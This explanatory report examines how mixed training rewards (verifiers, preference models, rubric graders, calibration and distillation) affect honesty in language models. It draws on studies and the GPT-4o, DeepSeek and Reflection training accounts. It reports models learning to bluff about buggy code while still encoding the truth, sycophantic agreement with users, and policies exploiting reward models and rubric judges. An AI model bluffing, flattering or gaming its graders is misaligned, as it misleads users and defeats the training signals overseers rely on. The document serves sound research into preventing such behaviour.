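The main experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* concern a worse case, where the reward pays for a claim that the verifier cannot check. The policy sees a Python function and has to say whether it is correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program tries that input. No test can prove a function correct, so the reward pays "correct" without checking. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. (Hidden tests could have exposed these particular bugs, but Bottman and Oblomkov left them out of the reward, so that each bug stands for one that tests miss.)

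Let $b$ be the payment for "correct", $r$ the payment for a working counterexample, and $p$ the share of the policy's counterexamples that work. A failed counterexample earns nothing, so an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average and a bluff earns $b$. In a group of $n$ rollouts on a buggy function, of which $k$ bluff, the expected advantages without division by the standard deviation are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

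Training should therefore preserve honesty if $pr/b > 1$. With $b = 0.3$ and $p = 0.735$, the reward $r$ for a working counterexample has to be more than about 0.41.

This comparison leaves out the correct functions in the training set. "Correct" is the right answer for those, and the updates that teach it also push the policy towards saying "correct" about buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov derive that a training step is expected to make the policy more honest about buggy functions exactly when

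$$\tilde p\, r > (1 + \kappa)\, b, \qquad \kappa = \frac{s\, c\, W_o}{b\, W_t}$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $h_i$ is the probability that the policy calls function $i$ buggy. The product $h_i(1-h_i)$ is 0.25 when the verdict is a coin flip and 0 when it is always the same, so it measures how far the verdict is still open.
- $W_t$ is the sum of $h_i(1-h_i)$ over the buggy functions, and $W_o$ is the same sum over the correct ones.
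- $\tilde p$ is the success rate of counterexamples, averaged over the buggy functions with $h_i(1-h_i)$ as weights.
- $c$ is how much less "buggy" earns than the right answer on a correct function. In the code task this equals $b$.
- $s$ is how strongly an update on a correct function moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy function. It is 0 if the two kinds don't affect each other and 1 if the policy treats them alike.

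The derivation is a first-order approximation that replaces each function's influence on every other function with an average. For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, $W_o/W_t$ was 1.04 and $s$ was 0.89 before reinforcement learning, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. Because $\tilde p$ was 0.67, also lower than $p$, $pr/b$ had to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the start. As the policy settles on the right verdict for correct functions, $W_o$ shrinks and the required $pr/b$ falls back towards 1.

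There is also a ceiling. Updates that reward "buggy" spill over onto correct functions, and above

$$\tilde p\, r = b + \frac{c\, W_o}{s'\, W_t}$$

they win there too. Here $s'$ is the influence in the other direction, from buggy functions to correct ones. For both code models the ceiling was at $pr/b$ of about 2.15 to 2.2, barely above the level at which honesty rises from the start.

The table shows the share of each kind of function that the two models judged correctly at the end of training, in per cent.

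| $pr/b$ | Qwen coder, buggy functions | Qwen coder, correct functions | Phi-3.5, buggy functions | Phi-3.5, correct functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 49 | 94 |
| 2.00 | 74 | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| 3.00 | 93 | 45 | 87 | 52 |

At a ratio of 0.95, both models bluffed about nearly every bug. At 1.25, the Qwen model fell to 0% before it began to recover, as the formula predicts for a ratio between 1 and $1+\kappa$. At 3, both models called about half the correct functions buggy. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct functions from training, the early fall disappeared, but after 30 steps the model called every correct function buggy.

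### Why honesty can be a race

The success rate $p$ also rises during training, because rewarding working counterexamples teaches the policy to write better ones. While $p$ is below the threshold, bluffs increasingly replace honest attempts, but the remaining attempts improve. Honest attempts increase again if $p$ passes the threshold before they disappear.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a logic task, where a 3-billion-parameter model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A program checks the evidence for "does not follow", but "follows" earns $b$ even without a valid proof. Their control was a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward as the checker at the start of training. It rewarded good and bad attempts alike, so it gave no incentive to improve. With $pr/b$ starting at 0.95, the share of honest verdicts fell in all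 four checker runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while it collapsed in all four lottery runs. The success rate in the checker runs had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which put $pr/b$ above 1.

The same reasoning suggests starting with a large reward and reducing it later. On harder logic problems, models first trained with rewards only for valid evidence stayed at least 67% honest in three runs, at a reward size where the model without that training fell to between 4% and 15%. Across seven combinations of task and starting model, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, defined as at most 20% honest verdicts.

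The collapsed models still encoded the distinction they had stopped reporting. On the easier logic task, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning still ranked statements that follow above those that don't in 92% to 99% of random pairs. However, its original cut-off no longer worked, because it now classified most of the statements that don't follow as following. The result supports the word "bluff" insofar as the information was still there.

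None of these runs included a preference model, but the formula can roughly estimate the effect of adding one. In the coding run at a ratio of 2, $b$ was 0.3 and an honest attempt earned 0.60 on average. Suppose a preference model gave 0.4 more to replies that call the user's code correct than to replies that report a bug. The bluff would then earn 0.7 on the same scale, and the ratio would fall to 0.86, below the threshold. A preference for good news could therefore undo a verifier reward that kept the model honest when used alone.

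The tested models had at most 3.8 billion parameters. Bottman and Oblomkov located each threshold between the nearest ratio at which every run collapsed and the nearest at which every run survived, but they tried most of those ratios in only one run. Ordinary GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, would also move the threshold. They calculate that it would sit near $r = b$ on one logic task, but they didn't train a model that way.

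### Preference models and agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's classic study of approval-seeking, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem even when they could identify the real author. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

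"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences were responsible for sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used those comparisons to predict the human choice. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

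In the formula that preference models use, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of only 0.24. If a group of rollouts differs only in whether the answer agrees with the user, ordinary GRPO turns even that small gap into advantages as large as a wider gap would produce.

Sharma and colleagues also optimised answers against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, and found that some kinds of sycophancy rose while others fell. When they used this model to pick the best of several answers, its picks were less truthful than when they first gave it a dialogue in which the user asked for the truth. People and preference models usually preferred truthful answers to well-written ones that confirmed a user's mistake, but sometimes they preferred the ones that confirmed the mistake.

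Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), however, point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They graded responses in three human preference datasets for agreeableness and labelled the validity of the user's claim. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

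| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, the preference for agreement is much weaker on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote between models, the preference is strongest on the claims where agreement is least appropriate. Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries, shows a slight preference for disagreement on those claims. The preference for agreement appears to depend heavily on who compares the answers and what instructions they are given.

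These figures describe the data, and a preference model trained on that data may learn a cruder pattern. If most users in a dataset are right, agreeing with them is usually a sign of a good answer, so the model may reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility. Their measure covers only agreement, so it doesn't show how preference models score a confident tone or an admission of failure.

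### What a rubric does to an admission of ignorance

Whether a rubric grader rewards honesty depends largely on its criteria. Under the medical rubric described earlier, an answer that admits it does not know the cause loses only the 0.7 points for naming it, so it scores 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76. An answer that confidently names the wrong cause also loses the 0.9 points for avoiding unsupported claims, so it scores 1.3 / 2.9 = 0.45.

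A guess about the cause thus gains 0.7 points if it is right and loses 0.9 if it is wrong. Guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 56% chance of being right, so the rubric works like a verifier with a penalty for errors. Without the criterion about unsupported claims, the admission and the wrong guess both score 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65, so guessing raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain, so they were probably closer to the version without that criterion. The calculation also assumes that the grader can identify a wrong cause.

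Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied a related problem, rubrics that reward agreement. From a catalogue of 3,602 values observed in real conversations, they chose 20 that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed selected values. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The effect is small, and they had looked for values that would produce it. Randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions. The experiment is best read as showing that a rubric emphasising values like empathy can teach sycophancy, not as an estimate of how often real rubrics do.

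### Four replies, three scorers

The table shows how each scorer treats four replies to a question that has a right answer. "Measured" means an experiment recorded the preference or its effect on a trained model. "Inferred" means the entry follows from the scoring rule or from related findings.

| Reply | Verifier | Preference model | Rubric grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Full score (measured) | Usually preferred (measured) | High if it covers the listed points (inferred) |
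| Honest admission of failure | Zero, so guessing pays better (measured) | Probably below a confident answer (inferred) | Beats a bluff only if the rubric penalises false claims (inferred) |
| Confident bluff | Zero if the program can check it, paid if it cannot (measured) | Probably high if it is convincing (inferred) | Undeserved credit if the grader believes its self-praise (measured) |
| Agreement with a user's error | Zero if the program checks the answer (inferred) | Sometimes preferred to a correction (measured) | Higher if the criteria stress support or harmony (measured) |

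The scorers' most useful disagreement is in the last row. If a user wrongly insists that 17 × 6 is 112, a preference model may give a high score to a reply that agrees, but a verifier gives it no reward. Adding the verifier should therefore limit sycophancy on questions with checkable answers. It doesn't help when a user wants to hear that quitting a job without savings is brave, because a verifier can't check that.

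Admissions of failure are less well protected. A verifier gives an admission and a detected bluff the same zero, so only the other scorers can separate them, as in the group where every program fails. If the preference model scores confident answers higher and the rubric lists only content, combining the three scorers does not correct the admission's disadvantage, because none of them rewards admitting failure. The preference model's entry is the least certain part of this argument, since it is an inference about what raters like.

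### Rewards for stating confidence accurately

One remedy is to make the policy state how sure it is and to score that statement. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask for an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and use the reward

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong one with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong one with zero confidence earns 0.

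If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward works out as

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so the policy earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the policy still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. At $p = 0.3$, a guess labelled 30% earns 0.09 on average, while the same guess labelled 100% earns −0.40.

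Not every scoring rule for confidence has the second property. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a 30% guess with honest confidence earns −0.31 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the policy would score higher by giving one.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also ran a maths version of the experiment. Calibration error ranges from 0 to 1, and "other tasks" are datasets outside the training domain.

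| Training | Accuracy, same task (%) | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks (%) | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Maths, before | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Maths, right-or-wrong reward | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
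| Maths, calibration reward | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy on the trained task. The right-or-wrong reward lowered calibration error on the trained tasks, presumably because the model became right more often while staying just as confident. It raised calibration error on other tasks, where accuracy improved much less. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the calibration gain came mostly from the calibration reward, not the prompt.

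An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. A version first trained to imitate examples of uncertainty analysis was the best calibrated of the maths models, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's. The reward also needs a verifier to check the answer, so it can't directly score comments on a poem.

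Combining a calibration reward with a preference model can train a policy to overstate its confidence. Suppose the preference model adds $\beta q$ to the reward because people like confident answers. The expected total is then $p^2 - (q-p)^2 + \beta q$, which is highest when the policy states a confidence of $p + \beta/2$ (up to the limit of 1) instead of $p$. With $\beta = 0.4$, a policy that is 30% sure does best by claiming 50%. The calibration reward alone would have trained it to say 30%, so this would be interference in the strict sense. Damani and colleagues did not combine their reward with a preference model, and the size of $\beta$ in real preference models is unknown.

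### Scoring the admission separately

OpenAI's work on confessions (December 2025) scores the model's main answer separately from a report the model writes on its own honesty. Suppose a bluff earns 0.8 for the main answer and a candid admission would earn 0.4. If that were the only score, being candid would lower the model's reward by 0.4. Because the report has its own score, the model can keep the 0.8 and still earn full marks for reporting that it bluffed, so it has less reason to hide the bluff.

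Scoring confessions separately leaves the reward for bluffing in the main answer unchanged, so a user who sees only that answer is no better off. The separate score also needs a grader that can tell a true confession from a false one, which is hardest for the errors that the first scorer missed. Both scores also train the same weights, so training on confessions may make main answers more candid, or training on main answers may make confessions less so, just as maths and chat training affected each other in the routed experiments.

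### Whether a better scorer would remove the conflict

The opposing view is that honesty and helpfulness conflict only when the scorer is badly specified, and much of the evidence supports it. A right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing, but adding a Brier term corrects this with almost no loss of accuracy on the trained task. Rewarding refusals on unanswerable problems restored that behavior. In the logic task, rewarding only valid evidence, whichever verdict it supported, kept 90% to 99.5% of verdicts honest throughout training.

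The last case worked because a program could check both verdicts. For code, a program can confirm only that a function has a bug, since tests cannot prove that there are none. A developer could stop rewarding the verdict "correct", but then training would not reinforce it for correct functions either. Increasing the reward for finding bugs instead led both models to report bugs that did not exist. It is fair to call such a reward badly specified, but that is little help to a developer who has no complete check to replace it with.

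A mixture can also go wrong when each scorer works correctly on its own. A preference model that adds $\beta q$ may accurately reflect what people like, and the Brier term correctly rewards calibration, but their sum teaches the policy to overstate its confidence by $\beta/2$. To prevent this, whoever sets the weights would have to notice that both rewards score the same sentence and exclude that sentence from the preference score.

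## What developers report about their own mixed runs

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards used to train GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. It withdrew the new version within days because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI partly blamed the balance between its reward signals, so the case is directly relevant to whether a mixture trades honesty for approval. Other developers have described milder problems in more technical detail.

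### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI builds such updates by separately testing many small changes to training, combining them into one model and evaluating that model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. The feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published before the full account, the company had also adjusted the model's default personality and focused too much on short-term feedback.

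The table separates what OpenAI observed from what it only believed.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic | Observed after release |
| Each change looked beneficial individually | Tests before release |
| Offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model | Tests before release |
| Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Observed before release |
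| Each change may have contributed to sycophancy once combined with the others | Early assessment |
| Together, the changes weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check | Belief |
| The thumbs data probably amplified the shift | Inferred from how user feedback tends to work |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Simple arithmetic makes the belief about the primary reward plausible. Suppose the primary reward and the new one are uncorrelated and have equal weights and equal standard deviations. Adding the new reward multiplies the standard deviation of the total by 1.41. If training divides the total by its standard deviation, as GRPO does, the effective weight of the primary reward falls from 1 to 0.71, although its nominal weight is unchanged. Without normalisation, its effective weight would stay at 1, but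 the new reward could still outweigh it wherever the two disagreed.

But the evidence doesn't establish that the rewards interacted. The thumbs reward may have been enough to make the model sycophantic by itself, in which case the problem was one faulty scorer rather than the mixture. The changes to memory, data or personality may also have mattered. OpenAI's separate tests of each change can't settle this, because none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. A change that looked beneficial in those tests could still have made the model more sycophantic.

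Two more training runs would help separate these explanations, one with the full update minus the thumbs reward and one with the old recipe plus that reward. If the old recipe with the thumbs reward produced as much flattery as the full update, the other changes would explain little of it. If only the full update produced that much, the changes must have interacted. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts describes such runs.

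The user trial missed the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judged the trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up clicks would naturally do well. Only the expert testers supplied independent evidence. OpenAI launched the model despite their doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

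The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to consider blocking launches over problems such as deception. It also said it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, although users have more time to discover that they followed bad advice.

### DeepSeek's move away from mixed runs

DeepSeek changed how it combined scorers over successive models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes simple routing, in which programs scored questions with checkable answers and a reward model scored everything else. If a question had a free-form reference answer, the reward model decided whether the response matched it. For creative writing, it judged the response without a reference. The team used programs wherever it could because they are hard to manipulate. It trained the reward model on data that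 included the reasoning behind each score, partly to make reward hacking less likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a second reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps that used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. The developers found that more steps with the preference reward might lead to reward hacking. Their evidence is a plot in which the reward rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls.

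This suggests that a preference model can damage a skill it does not score. However, the team does not say how Codeforces performance would have changed over the same number of steps with verifiers alone, or whether the plotted run included coding prompts with their own verifier. If it did, the preference reward outweighed a verifier that was still rewarding correct code; otherwise, the policy may have lost some of its coding skill simply because it was training on other things.

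The late start seems to have avoided visible damage. The table shows scores before and after the entire second stage.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat, language-model judge) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat, language-model judge) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
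| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Chat scores rose sharply, with no loss in maths or coding. But the first 1,300 steps used only reasoning prompts, and the table has no scores from when the preference rewards began. The final figures would look the same if coding had improved during those steps and then declined during the last 400. The chat gains are also partly circular, because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's prompt format to produce the preference pairs for its helpfulness model. The benchmark therefore probably measures something close to the reward itself.

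DeepSeek also trained a safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and only the matching model scored the response. A helpful but unsafe answer therefore never received two conflicting scores, and the policy had to learn to balance helpfulness and safety from different prompts.

DeepSeek did publish an ablation, a comparison of training with and without a component, for one of the summed rewards, which was for writing in the intended language. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language consistency of the reasoning stable, while consistency fell steadily without it. Maths scores were about the same, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

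DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning on reasoning, then fine-tuning on a broader set of examples, and then a final mixed stage. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alibaba followed the same sequence for the larger Qwen3 models, as did Xiaomi for MiMo 7B. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialists, used data from them to train the final model, and then put that model through the single mixed stage described earlier.

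DeepSeek dropped the mixed stage in its next model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that is largely the same as V3.2's, including the specialists, but uses a new method to merge more than ten of them in place of that stage. The company also stopped using conventional preference models. For tasks without a simple check, the policy itself grades answers against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers.

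DeepSeek says that using the policy as the grader makes the scores highly robust and requires few human annotations. But if the policy wrongly treats a confident summary as evidence of good work, it may both write such summaries and reward them. A separate grader might not share that fault.

### Merging experts by distillation

The technique that replaced the mixed stage is *on-policy distillation*. A developer first trains several experts from a common starting point, each with rewards suited to its own domain. A new model, the student, then writes its own answers to prompts from every domain. For each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the relevant expert. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the loss is

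$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is expert $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that expert. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ.

Suppose an expert admits failure in 20% of the tasks it fails, while the student initially does so in 60% of its own failures. If we treat the admission as a single choice, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or 0.38. It reaches zero only when the student also admits failure 20% of the time. Distillation therefore copies the expert's learned honesty or dishonesty, because the loss compares the student only with the expert.

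During the merger, there are no summed scores to normalise, so a preference model with a tiny weight can't determine the advantages in a group where every program fails. That can still happen while a developer trains an expert, if several scorers grade the same answer. The student still uses the same weights for every domain, so an update towards the chat expert can move it away from the maths expert. When that happens, distillation corrects the student more precisely than GRPO would, because it provides a target for every token rather than one advantage for the entire answer.

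Several developers cite interference as a reason for training separate experts. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which concerns a very small model, says that joint reinforcement learning has to reconcile updates that may compete, while training one domain after another risks making the result depend on the order. The developers trained separate experts for code, maths, knowledge and instruction following. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve experts to avoid sacrificing the best performance in one domain to achieve it in another.

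*Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialist models into one student with all verifier rewards switched off, so that only the specialists' probabilities guided the student. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the training of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash can combine the specialists' signal with outcome rewards, so the relative weights of the two signals matter again. For instance, if a specialist favors a confident but unsupported answer and a verifier rejects it, the student receives conflicting signals about the same answer.

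DeepSeek claims in passing that distillation practically avoids the loss of performance that often occurs with mixed reinforcement learning, but it gives no figures to support the comparison. The spread of the method is not strong evidence of severe interference either, because separate experts also have practical advantages. Different teams can train and test them independently and replace one without repeating the work on the others.

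### Beam and its two experts

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection gives the most informative account of this approach. It describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection trained two experts from the same checkpoint. The agentic expert learned coding, maths, science, web search and professional work such as writing reports. The alignment expert learned conversation, instruction following, factual accuracy, safety and general tool use.

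Reflection separated its experts but still trained the alignment expert with all three kinds of scorer: programs, rubrics and a generative reward model. The generative reward model is a language model that compares answers, and the team had calibrated it to human preferences. The team says its goals were often in tension, for example when helpfulness came at the expense of accuracy.

#### Follow-up questions that spread to chat

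One form of interference appeared during this training. Some tool-use tasks involved a simulated customer who did not reveal everything at the start, so the model had to ask questions to succeed. After training on these tasks, it also began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The habit rewarded in the tool-use tasks had apparently spread to these conversations, which had a different scorer.

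Reflection responded by adding two graders to the preference reward. One penalised unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions and self-validation. The other penalised withholding an answer, for example by asking for clarification or refusing without good reason. Each grader produced a factor that multiplied the preference score:

$$R = R_{\text{pref}} \times f_{\text{unnecessary}} \times f_{\text{withheld}}$$

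Suppose a charming answer with a needless question gets a preference score of 0.9 and a factor of 0.7 from the first grader. Its reward is 0.63, less than that of a plainer answer with a preference score of 0.7 and no penalty. Reflection set the size of each penalty according to how often human labels agreed with the grader, and reports that unnecessary questions became less common, but does not say by how much.

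The cause is not entirely certain, because Reflection describes the questions as leakage from the tool-use tasks but also lists them among the common ways of gaming the preference reward. The preference model may have reinforced a habit that the tool-use tasks introduced. A run without those tasks would show how much of the problem the preference model could have caused alone.

The second grader might also affect honesty. It penalises unwarranted refusals, so it could mistakenly punish a model for admitting that it lacks the information to answer. Reflection guarded against the opposite mistake elsewhere in the run by rewarding abstention.

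#### Paying the model to abstain

About 3% of the alignment expert's reinforcement learning tasks were short factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A correct answer earns 0.5 more than an abstention and a wrong answer earns 0.5 less, so this is the earlier rule of penalising errors with $\lambda = 1$.

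Reflection first tried a five-level reward that gave confident answers more credit than hedged ones when they were right and less when they were wrong. But the judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. The team then switched to three levels and counted a hedged answer as an abstention, so "Probably 1948, but I'm not sure" now earns 0.5 whether or not 1948 is right. The new rule is harder to exploit, but it doesn't reward accuracy in hedged guesses.

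The policy rarely abstained at the start, so reinforcement learning had few abstentions to reward. Reflection therefore fine-tuned the policy before reinforcement learning on examples, two thirds of which were abstentions. Reflection also selected questions on which the policy's attempts received different rewards, so that each group of rollouts would produce useful advantages.

The rate of confident errors then fell, while accuracy on questions that the model already knew stayed roughly constant. The training also made longer reasoning less likely to turn an abstention into a wrong answer. Of the test questions on which the model abstained with little reasoning, 41% became wrong answers with longer reasoning before reinforcement learning, and 12% did afterwards. This is some of the best evidence from a production run that one part of a reward mixture can improve honesty without making the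 model refuse everything. But it covers only short factual questions, and Reflection does not separate the effect of the calibration reward from that of the other 97% of the tasks.

#### Exploited rewards, and attempts to anticipate them

The helpfulness reward caused more trouble. The generative reward model compared each answer with a fixed answer from another model and returned one of five levels. It judged nine attributes, including correctness, appropriate expression of uncertainty and sycophantic tone. In the first version of the recipe, scores on Reflection's own conversation tests peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. In the second version, they stopped improving early. Scores rose throughout training only after the team used stronger judges and better comparison answers and fixed the exploits it found. The team also subtracted a length penalty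 because the reward model rated longer answers higher.

Reflection treated fresh human judgements as its main defence. Every two weeks, it collected ratings of answers from the latest versions of the model, with five people rating each pair. A single quality factor dominated the ratings and correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. Good answers may usually be good in every respect, or people who like an answer may tend to rate it as more correct. In the second case, rating answers on nine attributes offers less protection than it appears to against answers that are pleasing but wrong.

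For tasks with explicit formatting rules, a program and a language model both had to approve an answer before it received any reward. When trained with the program alone, the policy had learned to avoid the actual task. A one-word reply, for instance, satisfies a limit of 50 words but probably does not answer the question. Here the language model corrected a fault in the verifier, although people usually expect verifiers to correct language-model judges.

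No program could tell whether a professional document was good, so a judge marked each one against a rubric. A second judge looked for attempts to game the criteria and set the reward to zero if it found any. Reflection also screened tasks before training by giving the same finished work to two judges, one with the rubric and one that assessed only whether the work achieved its purpose. If they disagreed, the rubric might be open to exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues used a similar comparison after training to find faults in their rubrics.

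The team also found a way to predict which habits training would strengthen. Let $\pi$ be the share of rollouts that show a habit, and let $g$ be the reward gap between rollouts with and without it, in standard deviations of the group's rewards. If $L$ is the log-odds of the habit (the logarithm of $\pi/(1-\pi)$), then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\,\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that describes how fast the recipe learns. The reasoning starts from the fact that advantages in a group average zero. Rollouts with the habit have an average advantage of $g(1-\pi)$, and the others have $-g\pi$. Multiplying each figure by the share of rollouts it applies to gives $g\pi(1-\pi)$ upwards for the habit and the same amount downwards for its alternatives, which explains the factor of 2.

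The habit grows if $g$ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. A habit that appears in 2% of rollouts initially changes at about one-thirteenth the rate of one that appears in 50%, because $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.02 instead of 0.25. Reflection had to teach the model to abstain before it could reward abstention because, under this formula, no reward has any effect when $\pi$ is zero.

When a run mixes scorers, $g$ depends on the total reward, so a penalty from one scorer can reverse a habit that another encourages. Reflection measured $g$ at the start of training and used the forecasts to decide how to change its rewards. For example, it reduced formulaic templates and unnecessary formatting. A related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would rise. Across 318 runs, its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler method.

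This is a promising tool for predicting the direct effect of a mixed reward, but it probably would not have predicted the spread of follow-up questions. The formula accounts for how a habit affects rewards on the prompts being scored, whereas the habit of asking follow-up questions seems to have arisen from rewards on different prompts.

#### What the merged model kept

Reflection merged the experts by first fine-tuning a student on examples from both and then using on-policy distillation. The agentic expert supervised all coding, maths, science and search prompts, and the alignment expert supervised all conversation, safety and factual calibration prompts. For instruction following and long documents, Reflection picked one of the two at random for each rollout.

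When two experts supervise the same prompt, the student learns a compromise. Suppose the agentic expert would admit a problem 90% of the time and the alignment expert 50% of the time, and each is equally likely to supervise. The average loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to the geometric means of the experts' probabilities. These means are 0.67 for admitting the problem and 0.22 for concealing it, so the student admits it 75% of the time. Merging can therefore weaken the more honest expert's influence even without a reward.

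The table shows how the merged model compared with the experts. A dash means that Reflection gives no score for that expert.

| Benchmark | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 62.2 | — | 67.1 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 43.4 | — | 40.2 |
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 97.3 | — | 96.9 |
| τ³ Banking (tool use) | — | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | — | 77.3 | 79.3 |
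| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge and abstention) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

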